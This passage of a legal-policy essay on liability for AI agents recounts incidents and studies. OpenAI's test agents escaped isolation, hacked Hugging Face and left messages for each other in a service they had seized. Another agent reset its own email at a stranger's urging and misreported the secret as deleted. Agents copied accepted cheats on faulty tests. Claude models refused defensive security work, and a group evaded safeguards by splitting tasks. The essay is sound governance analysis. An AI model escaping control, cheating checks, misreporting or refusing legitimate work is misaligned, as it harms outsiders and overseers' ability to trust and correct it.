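The bill would reject part of each side's position in the Amazon case. A large platform couldn't exclude outside agents simply because they compete with its own. It could refuse an unregistered agent or one that repeatedly helps with fraud. It could also set reasonable security standards, but it would have to report any refusal under them to the FTC and give the agent's provider time to fix the problem. Agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorization, according to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark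 Warner. That conflicts with Perplexity's view that an assistant should be indistinguishable from its user. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill is designed for agents that enter through a separate interface and doesn't address those that, like Comet, control the customer's browser.

The $190 purchase would clearly go against the customer's directions. But under the June draft, the developer is responsible for failing to take reasonable measures or for a pattern of violations, and one such order may not prove either. If the FTC found a violation, it would count each affected customer separately when setting a fine, so a developer whose agent overspends for thousands of people could face a large one. The customer could complain to the FTC, but the draft doesn't give them a right to sue for the money.

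According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also does not settle when an agent can legally bind a customer, or how customers, sellers, platforms and developers should share a loss. The firm gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. That case is harder than the shoe purchase because the customer set no enforceable limit. The June draft would create a working group to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", but the group would cover only harm to businesses and the government, not consumers. For purchases like the shoes, a simple addition would require the developer to refund the customer whenever its agent exceeds a recorded spending limit.

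The FTC would enforce all this, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers in April 2026 that it shouldn't become an overarching regulator of AI. He said it would use its existing powers against deceptive claims about AI and fraud that AI makes easier (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Those powers could reach a developer that advertises a firm spending limit and sells an agent that ignores it. They would be harder to use against a developer that promises nothing and tells customers to check every order themselves.

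## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

After a bad purchase, the customer, the agent developer and the merchant can each blame the others. It was much harder for OpenAI to blame others in July 2026, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a third party whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, turned them into agents, deployed them and set their tasks, so it was the model developer, agent developer, deployer and user.

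OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its part, it explained that the models were looking for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, also took part.

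According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The agents also used four accounts on four other outside services.

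### From the first warning to the disclosure

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging unauthorized messages, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and takes the service offline |
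| July 7 | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system broke in |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring detects suspicious activity in its own systems, and staff begin stopping tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
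| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and was already containing it when OpenAI got in touch. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, recounts that Hugging Face's staff first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models. Those models refused much of the defensive work because of safety rules meant to hinder hackers, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

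### How one company handled the oversight tasks

Only OpenAI could contain the models, since no outsider had any control over its test environment. It had tested the isolation beforehand, but the isolation still failed. One unexpected failure might be excusable, but by July 5 OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal service. It repaired the service and, on July 7, restarted the tests without yet understanding what the agents' behavior meant for containment in general.

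OpenAI had also set the tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. An ordinary user usually can't tell that a task is impossible, but OpenAI had the results of earlier attempts and could have given the agents an acceptable way to stop.

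The lack of monitoring was the most avoidable failure. OpenAI already had software that read the models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had improved that monitor with hindsight, so the version available in July might have done worse. Still, even a few hours' warning could have given staff time to intervene.

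The tests also ran without the protections that customers get. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI had a reason to remove safeguards that would have hidden what the models could do, but that reason didn't apply to the monitor, which can watch a model without restricting it.

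The staff who could have stopped the test on June 27 advised against stopping it. An alert about suspicious network activity may be easy to dismiss during a test of hacking skills, because the test is supposed to produce such activity. The leaders handling the July 5 incident also didn't grasp the importance of the agents' messages, which another team had seen in May. In the clinic example, news of a model update could easily get lost as it passed from one company to another. The warning at OpenAI didn't reach the people who needed it even though it only had to pass between teams.

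So putting every role in one company doesn't ensure that anyone carries out the duties. It settles which company should act and lets one chain of command see the logs, change the safeguards and halt the work. Someone in that company still has to be responsible for each task and accept that doing it will slow research.

A week after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of noticing the activity in its own systems, so most of the delay came from poor monitoring. While investigating, OpenAI also found that agents in unrelated research had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, though it found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in. If OpenAI had noticed at the time, it could have warned Hugging Face about six weeks earlier.

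Outside reviewers became involved only after the harm. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of events. METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from advanced AI, examined the models' behavior and published their own report on August 26. The safety committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the company's review. OpenAI had brought in the outside reviewers and held most of the evidence they needed, so the best check on its account may be the timeline Hugging Face published in late July. Hugging Face based that timeline on its own investigation, with some help from OpenAI.

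### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On August 18, OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices and said it was rewriting its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

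OpenAI now requires the reasoning monitor for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which seems right when a mistake would harm people outside the company.

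On September 20, with these measures in place, an agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. That was much faster than in July, when agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to discover this. But it took two and a half hours to stop the job, so staff broke the 30-minute rule if it applied to this alert. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

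OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping its models. According to the company's *Control Room*, the system covers all research jobs in which a model produces output, and it halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It doesn't depend on each researcher building a stop function, and if it fails, the models stop too. A faster switch would have made no difference on June 27, however, because the staff decided not to intervene.

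OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review that the model must pass before moving from one to the next. The table is based on the summary in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems, with no internet connection during training of the most capable models | Isolation and monitoring |
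| Internal deployment | In staff's real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Training the model to behave as intended, automated checks and monitoring |
| External deployment | With customers | Training, automated checks and investigation of misuse afterwards |

The stages roughly follow OpenAI's changing roles, from developer to deployer to supplier, and each role calls for different precautions. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet rely on a model's training to prevent harm, so it limits what the model can reach. Once staff use the model for real work, OpenAI has to loosen those limits, and a mistake could directly affect the company's own systems. The review before internal deployment therefore matters even if no customer ever uses the model.

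Everyone with the power to halt a model under this scheme is part of OpenAI or sits on the board committee that oversees it. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, outsiders are to be involved earlier. Four organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) are to examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They do this by agreement with OpenAI, whereas the European Commission was reportedly planning a formal investigation.

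OpenAI also changed how it discloses incidents. In September it revealed six more, the earliest from the previous October, in which models had hidden mistakes, sought credentials they weren't allowed to use, or put files on the public internet. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's new voluntary procedure, which lets any employee flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which will usually involve third parties, take longer.

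An incident like the one at Hugging Face would therefore probably go on the slowest track. OpenAI may issue an early notice, and a careful investigation takes time, but victims need to change their passwords long before anyone can explain why a model misbehaved. A separate deadline, measured in hours, for warning the people affected would suit them better than a faster public report.

### What California's AB 316 does and doesn't settle

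Under a California law, AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI did all three, so although nobody there ordered the attack, the company can't use that defense, which is similar to what Air Canada argued about its chatbot.

AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still dispute that its conduct caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was partly at fault. If Hugging Face sued for negligence in California, it would still have to prove a duty of care, a breach, causation and a loss the law compensates.

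Breach looks like the easiest of these to prove. OpenAI had warnings in May and June, restarted its tests after a serious security incident and left its best monitor off. OpenAI's estimate that the monitor would have raised an alarm in time also helps show causation. OpenAI could reply that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. But a court could ask whether it was foreseeable that models trained and tested for hacking would attack an outsider if they escaped, even if nobody could have predicted how.

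OpenAI could also point to weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and to users who had left their credentials exposed, and a court might reduce the damages for those reasons. But it would be odd to let OpenAI escape liability altogether, since Hugging Face had no part in the test and no chance to prepare for it.

The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle, because California courts generally don't allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss unless there was a special relationship between the parties or some injury to a person or property. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion, replace credentials and repair its systems. It might argue that interfering with its servers damaged its property, but AB 316 doesn't help with that argument. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense and to release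 the details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A court would be unlikely to order either in an ordinary negligence case.

Hacking law fits the incident badly too. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that the offense requires knowingly breaking into a system. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court treated the shopping assistant as a tool of customers who wanted it to enter their accounts, whereas OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to stay inside the test. AB 316 can't solve this problem, because the accuser has to prove intent and the statute only limits what the defendant can argue.

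### Negligence, strict liability and rules in advance

Legal scholars disagree about whether a claimant should have to prove carelessness. Ryan Calo and Maarten Herbosch are among those who argue for negligence, which requires this proof. Its main advantage is that it judges people's decisions, so a court doesn't have to work out what a model "intended". It also gives companies a reason to be careful, since a company that takes reasonable precautions owes nothing. In OpenAI's case, a court would have to decide whether a careful laboratory would have resumed the tests on July 7 without the monitor.

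That question is hard to answer, partly because courts often look at what other companies in the same business do, and few companies run tests like these. If those that do all left their monitors off, OpenAI could argue that it met the normal standard, although a court can find a whole industry careless. The claimant also needs evidence from inside OpenAI. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, and OpenAI published an unusually detailed report. If the agents had used someone's account on a smaller service, that person would have far less evidence.

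One argument, published in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is that developers should be liable because they are best placed to prevent harm. The Hugging Face incident fits this argument unusually well because OpenAI could change the model, the test and the safeguards, and no customer had modified any of them. The argument is less convincing for the clinic, which chooses what its agent may do to the calendar. It also leaves open whether developers should be liable only when they are careless.

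Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its loss. American courts already apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, mainly because serious risks remain even when everyone takes care. Testing a powerful model's hacking abilities with reduced safeguards looks somewhat similar, but OpenAI's own account undermines the comparison. If ordinary monitoring would have caught the agents in time, reasonable care could have prevented the harm, which suggests that negligence is the better fit. The EU's new product liability rules are also strict, but they would help little here because OpenAI never put the research model on the market.

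Strict liability, unlike negligence, also makes a company consider whether to do something dangerous at all. Suppose a test is worth 6 to the company but carries an expected loss of 10 for outsiders, even after every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a careful company would run the test, because outsiders would bear the loss. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay 10, so it would cancel the test.

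That is a good result only if nobody else benefits from the test. If its findings are also worth 8 to the public, for instance because they help defenders prepare, the total benefit is 14 and the test is worth running. The company would still cancel it, because it receives only 6 of the benefit and pays for all the harm. Cybersecurity tests are plausibly like this. Strict liability might therefore need to come with public funding for useful tests, or a cap on damages for companies that meet demanding safety standards.

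Ketan Ramakrishnan warns that liability alone can discourage developers from investigating risks, because the resulting records can help a claimant show that the harm was foreseeable. Reed and colleagues give a similar warning about monitoring. The June 27 alert would be some of Hugging Face's best evidence, and it exists only because OpenAI was monitoring its network with a tool. A company without such a tool might look less blameworthy in court, unless someone asked why it wasn't monitoring.

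Negligence law can reduce the incentive not to investigate by treating a failure to investigate as careless in itself. Strict liability weakens that incentive further, since ignorance is no defense and investigating may reveal a cheap way to avoid paying. But under either rule, a company may prefer not to keep records that would connect its agents to the victim. Hugging Face learned that OpenAI was responsible because OpenAI told it. If companies face large claims whenever they come forward, some may keep quiet and hope nobody traces the agent.

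This is the best argument for rules that apply before any harm, because they can require a company to look and to report what it finds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accepts part of this argument and proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to make developers, model hosting services, deployers and users each secure the systems they control. That is close to task-based allocation, and in July it would have made OpenAI responsible for its test environment and Hugging Face for its own servers. Spreading the duties this widely would also suit OpenAI. A rule about securing one's own systems wouldn't by itself require anyone to warn a victim.

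Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23 and cited the incident as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the act would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would have to report only a short list of serious events, including at least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only if these happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

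The bill's draft is dated July 13, before the break-in was public, and it fits the incident poorly. OpenAI's models were in a structured test when they escaped, so OpenAI could argue that the bill's testing exemption left it with nothing to report. A shutdown order wouldn't have helped, because the intrusion was over before OpenAI knew about it. Lawmakers could have the exemption end as soon as an agent reaches a system outside the company. They could also require developers to have a working monitor before such a test begins. An inspector could have checked for a monitor on July 7, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

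## Agents that take instructions from strangers and other agents

OpenAI's own staff set the tasks for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But an agent with an email address or access to a group chat can receive requests from anyone who writes to it, so the person whose request leads to a harmful action may have no connection to the people who built or deployed the agent.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what can go wrong when agents take instructions from strangers and other agents. They ran six agents for two weeks and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging, tools and a long-term memory. Four used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had file storage, could run commands on a virtual machine, and could rewrite its own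 operating instructions. It exchanged messages with people and other agents by email and on Discord, a group chat service.

Each agent had an "owner", who configured it and controlled its permissions, much as the clinic does with its scheduling agent. Everyone else was a "non-owner". The researchers looked for failures and did not measure how common they were. OpenClaw was still at an early stage and often broke down.

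### How an agent disabled its own email

In the first case study, a non-owner asked an agent named Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but revealed on a public channel that the secret existed. The non-owner then asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, and when she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm.

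Ash then deleted the email setup on its own machine and lost access to its mail. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the setup by hand.

Ash asked for approval before its most drastic step, as many lists of safeguards recommend, but it asked the person making the request. An approval step protects the owner only if the approval has to come from someone with authority over what the agent is about to change.

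### The owner, the stranger and the laboratory

Shapira and colleagues say responsibility could fall on the owner, the user who triggered the action, or the organization that deployed the agent, but they don't choose among the three.

The owner chose to run the agent and controlled its permissions. A rule that only the owner could approve a reset would probably have prevented the damage. But the owner didn't know about the reset beforehand, so it would be unfair to blame them for not stepping in. The owner's duty should be to set limits in advance.

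The non-owner contributed most directly. She knew the reset was drastic and approved it twice. But she was in a test that encouraged people to break the agents, and she may not have known what else the owner used the email setup for. Outside a laboratory, a stranger who deliberately causes damage should be liable for it, but giving strangers an oversight duty would make little sense because some of them will be attackers.

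The laboratory, as the deploying organization, gave non-owners access to the agents. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the framework's developers are at fault for giving Ash unrestricted access to its machine. But they also list that access among their project's choices, which suggests the laboratory was responsible. In a company, the owner might be a single employee, and the employer would decide which permissions employees may give their agents. An injured outsider could also find the employer more easily than the employee, and the employer would be better able to pay.

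OpenClaw's developers could still require the owner's approval for destructive commands by default, and Moonshot could train its model to resist pressure. Training alone probably won't be enough. According to Shapira and colleagues, a model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text, and can't reliably identify which has authority. They consider this a basic feature of such models rather than a fixable bug.

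The clinic's agent has the same problem, because any patient can write to it. Patients should be able to move their own appointments but not anyone else's. The software firm can build permissions that depend on who is asking, and the clinic can decide what patients, receptionists and managers may each do. This only works if the agent can establish who is writing. In another case study, an agent accepted an impostor as its owner.

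### Three agents that all follow instructions

Some of the agents in the study also influenced each other. One warned another about a researcher's suspicious requests, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. But the agent Ash, without being asked, gave another agent a set of rules that a non-owner could secretly edit. This exposed the second agent's owner to a stranger who had never contacted that agent.

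Harm can also arise when nobody is attacking and no agent disobeys. Suppose the clinic tells its scheduling agent to fill Friday's empty appointments, and the agent finds two others to help, each from a different company:

- The scheduling agent offers each appointment to the next patient on the waiting list.
- The messaging agent texts the patient. If there is no reply within two hours, it reports that the patient declined, so that someone else can have the appointment.
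- The waiting-list agent removes anyone who has declined an offer.

A patient who needs an urgent scan is at work and misses the text. The messaging agent reports the lack of reply as "declined", so the waiting-list agent removes the patient from the list. Both agents followed their instructions, but the messaging company didn't know that a refusal would have this effect, and the waiting-list company was unaware that "declined" could mean silence. Testing each agent separately would probably have missed the problem.

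In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that liability rules aren't ready for such cases because they assume a single chain, in which one company develops an AI system, another deploys it and a user directs it. Here the scheduling agent chose its helpers while working, so no person chose the combination, and the clinic may not know which agents took part.

This makes several legal doctrines hard to apply. Product liability rules for components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts beforehand, so a court would have to decide whether the scheduling agent's developer "assembled" a product from parts it never picked. Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorized the work, and that authorization is hard to trace once agents pass jobs between companies. To divide damages among several wrongdoers, courts need to know what each one contributed,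 but most systems don't adequately record what agents tell each other.

Srinivasan also objects that AB 316, the California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, doesn't specify which of three companies loses that defense. This objection seems less serious, because the statute's wording could cover all three. The bigger problem is that each company can still argue that another company's agent caused the harm.

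An earlier paper, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025), is somewhat more optimistic about existing law. It would mostly treat an AI agent's bad choice of helpers as its principal's failure to supervise it. The clinic might therefore be at fault for letting its agent recruit any helper it found. If a court can't separate the causes, it can hold each company liable for the full loss and leave them to divide it among themselves.

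However, Gabison and Xian assumed systems of up to a few dozen agents with defined roles, and doubted that systems with a hundred or more would soon come into wide use. Their analysis also doesn't rule out that everyone was careful. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), which summarizes discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, leaves open who should bear a loss that nobody could have foreseen. Strict liability would spare the patient a dispute over shares of liability, but the group worried that it could make companies liable for almost anything and encourage others to be careless.

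Srinivasan's main remedy is to require a log at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. In the clinic, this log would show the word "declined" passing from one agent to the next. But logs don't always make the cause clear. *Who&When*, a benchmark for finding the source of failures in groups of agents, tested methods in which an AI model reads the record and judges what went wrong. According to *AUDITA* (2026), the best of them identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time and the step where it went wrong only 14.2 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but it would still be wrong to look for a single agent at fault when the harm comes from two reasonable rules that conflict. *AUDITA* also warns that companies will dispute the logs themselves once money is at stake.

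### How cheating spreads through a group

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. Vaid wrote down the design, predictions and planned analysis of each experiment before running it.

The agents had to solve programming problems, but each problem had one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Writing code specifically to pass the faulty test counted as cheating. In many of the experiments, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

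| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network, no neighbor that cheated | 2% |
| In a network, at least one neighbor that cheated | 44% |

The figures come from several experiments, so the rows aren't all directly comparable. For the last two rows, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds.

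The comparison between neighbors may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because agents near each other were also working on the same problem, and some problems may be easier to cheat on. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label. When a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 percent to 68 percent. The label seems to act partly as permission, but the cheat also gives other agents a working method, which may be why many copied it even after a rejection.

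In the first round of one experiment, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system would accept code if it passed the visible tests. Whoever writes such a sentence is therefore doing oversight work, even if it looks like a technical detail.

The results don't apply equally to every model. About four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the habit doesn't always persist.

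### Who could have seen the spread

A developer that tested its agent alone would have seen it cheat about 7 percent of the time and might have judged it fairly reliable. An agent in the large networks could see only its six neighbors. The AI reviewer recognized nearly every cheat and approved only 1 of 172, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it. Only someone with access to the whole record could have seen the same trick spreading from agent to agent, and to stop it, that person would also have needed the power to change the record.

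Honest agents could help if the system delivered their warnings early enough. After the same warning from a teammate, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, and 82 percent cheated when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid also describes research in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it.

According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a group of mathematical agents at Google DeepMind used a shared library to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. One agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, and others came across them while looking for good techniques. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. Whoever ran the library was best placed to investigate why every open problem suddenly had a proof.

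Agents may share ideas through channels nobody intended. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in an internal service they had taken over. One reasoned that it should continue the attack because other agents were doing it. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI cleared this first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set up another. He warns that monitoring agents one by one can miss harm that is split between them. In 2025, a hacking group got a spying campaign past Anthropic's safeguards by breaking it into harmless-looking tasks for separate copies of Claude.

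### Giving the duty to whoever runs the orchestration layer

The companion report from Singapore would make whoever runs the orchestration layer, which distributes the work, responsible for keeping oversight coherent across all the agents. Vaid's experiments support this, because the layer's operator can often decide what agents see and when the system accepts their work. The experiments also suggest that the operator should accept code only after it passes hidden tests and deliver any warnings before accepting it, as Vaid recommends. The operator should also be able to reverse an acceptance. Removing rejected cheats from the record seems sensible too, though Vaid didn't test it.

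It is less clear who "runs" the layer. In the clinic, the software firm built the scheduling agent that coordinates the others, but the clinic deployed it. Srinivasan suggests that the coordinating agent's developer could be held primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. This would give the software firm a reason to keep good logs. Holding the firm responsible would be unfair if the clinic had connected an unsuitable messaging agent against the firm's advice, but the firm could use its logs to show that.

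The operator may also know less than its position suggests. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a coordinating agent has authority over the others but sees little of their reasoning, and the others lack the wider context. The scheduling agent would see the report that a patient declined, but not the two-hour rule behind it. So the operator should find out how another company's agent uses important terms, and test the agents together, before connecting it.

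Gabison and Xian warn that if the operator were solely liable, the suppliers of the other agents would have no reason to improve them. Splitting the loss between the companies would weaken everyone's incentives, as Holmström showed. It would be better for the operator to compensate the patient first and then recover the full loss from a supplier whose agent broke an agreed rule. If no agent broke a rule, the operator should bear the loss, because it was responsible for making sure the rules worked together.

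All of this assumes that somebody runs the whole system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's government, distinguishes three settings. The examples and the last column apply its distinction to the clinic.

| Setting | In the clinic | Who could hold the duty |
|---|---|---|
| One organization governs every agent | The clinic controls all three agents | The clinic |
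| Several organizations follow shared rules | The agents work together on a hospital group's platform | The platform's operator for the shared rules and records, and each company for its own agent |
| No central authority governs the agents | The scheduling agent finds its helpers on the open internet | Nobody for the whole system, and each deployer for its own agent |

The orchestration duty works best in the first setting, which is also the most common. Consultations for the Australian report in mid-2026 found that few companies had deliberately connected agents across different parts of the business, let alone with other companies. In the second setting, the platform can hold the duty only if its rules let it see the handoffs and suspend another company's agent.

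In the third setting, nobody has the duty to oversee the agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, already hosts agents belonging to many people. After Ash posted about the email incident there, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. Nobody had assigned either agent to the other, so no orchestrator could correct the accusation. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when an agent picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on such a platform, nobody may be able to trace its conduct to one person's choices. The platform's owner could remove a false post or block an agent, but doesn't control what agents do elsewhere with what they learned.

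Each deployer can still control what its own agent accepts from outside. The clinic could have a receptionist phone patients before removing them from its waiting list on another agent's word. That would have protected the patient even though nobody oversaw all three agents. Tomašev and colleagues' "liability firebreaks" are similar in that an agent would have to accept liability for what happens further down the chain or ask for fresh authority before continuing.

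Such limits would do less to stop harmful behavior that spreads slowly through many organizations' agents. Each deployer might see one odd result and fix it without learning that hundreds of others had seen the same thing. Someone would have to collect reports from deployers, but a deployer whose only duty is to guard its own agent wouldn't have to send any.

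## Identifiers that link an agent to a responsible party

To report another organization's agent, a deployer must first find out whose agent it is. Suppose an unknown agent books 30 appointments at a clinic in one night, all under invented names. The receptionist can cancel the bookings but doesn't know whom to call to stop the next batch. An agent identifier is meant to solve this problem. It is a verifiable label, attached to an agent or to one running copy of it, that links to information about who is responsible for the agent.

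*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is a detailed early proposal for such identifiers. It compares them to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. The model's name wouldn't be enough, because thousands of people may be using the same model while only one of them is using it to fill a particular clinic's calendar.

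### What the label identifies

Chan and colleagues would label each "instance" of an AI system. An instance is roughly one conversation, defined as a context window (the text the model is working from) together with the user who started it. Two instances of the same product can behave differently because their users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them.

The ID has two parts. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the product followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are any other useful information, either included in the ID or linked from it. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with these attributes: a document describing the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They would attach the user's identity only when the stakes are high, for example when a company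 connects an agent to critical infrastructure.

The links between instances are useful when agents create other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates several subagents through different AI companies. The phone service stores each subagent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police might also find them by tracing internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time in this case.

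### Who issues the ID and who checks it

The company that runs the agent for its users would normally issue the ID, because it can usually tell when a new instance starts. In the clinic's case, that company is probably the software firm. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* adds that such companies tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs. The agent would send the ID with each request so that a phone service, a bank or another agent could check it. Auditors and regulators could get it later from records.

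The check has to guard against three kinds of fraud: altering an ID in transit, forging one in a company's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures expose forgeries. To stop an attacker from reusing a genuine ID, the company has to bind it to the particular messages its agent sends.

A genuine ID can still contain wrong information. Chan and colleagues point out that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. They also leave open how someone who receives an ID should decide whether to trust its issuer.

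### Why anyone would adopt it

An agent's owner has little reason to volunteer an ID that makes complaints easier, so the pressure has to come from others. A bank could refuse large transfers from agents without an ID, a website could limit how many requests those agents make, and a government could require IDs for particularly consequential services.

Chan and colleagues cite HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, as an encouraging precedent. It became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that didn't use it. The comparison is imperfect because adopting HTTPS removed the warning and carried little risk for website owners, while identifying an agent makes its owner easier to sue. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs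 use services, perhaps with tighter limits.

### Identity, authority and duty

For human staff, an employer uses a badge to show who an employee is, a separate signed purchase order to show what the employee may buy, and a job description to set out what the employee must check. An AI agent's identifier is like the badge, but it is easy to assume that it also establishes what the agent may do and what it must check.

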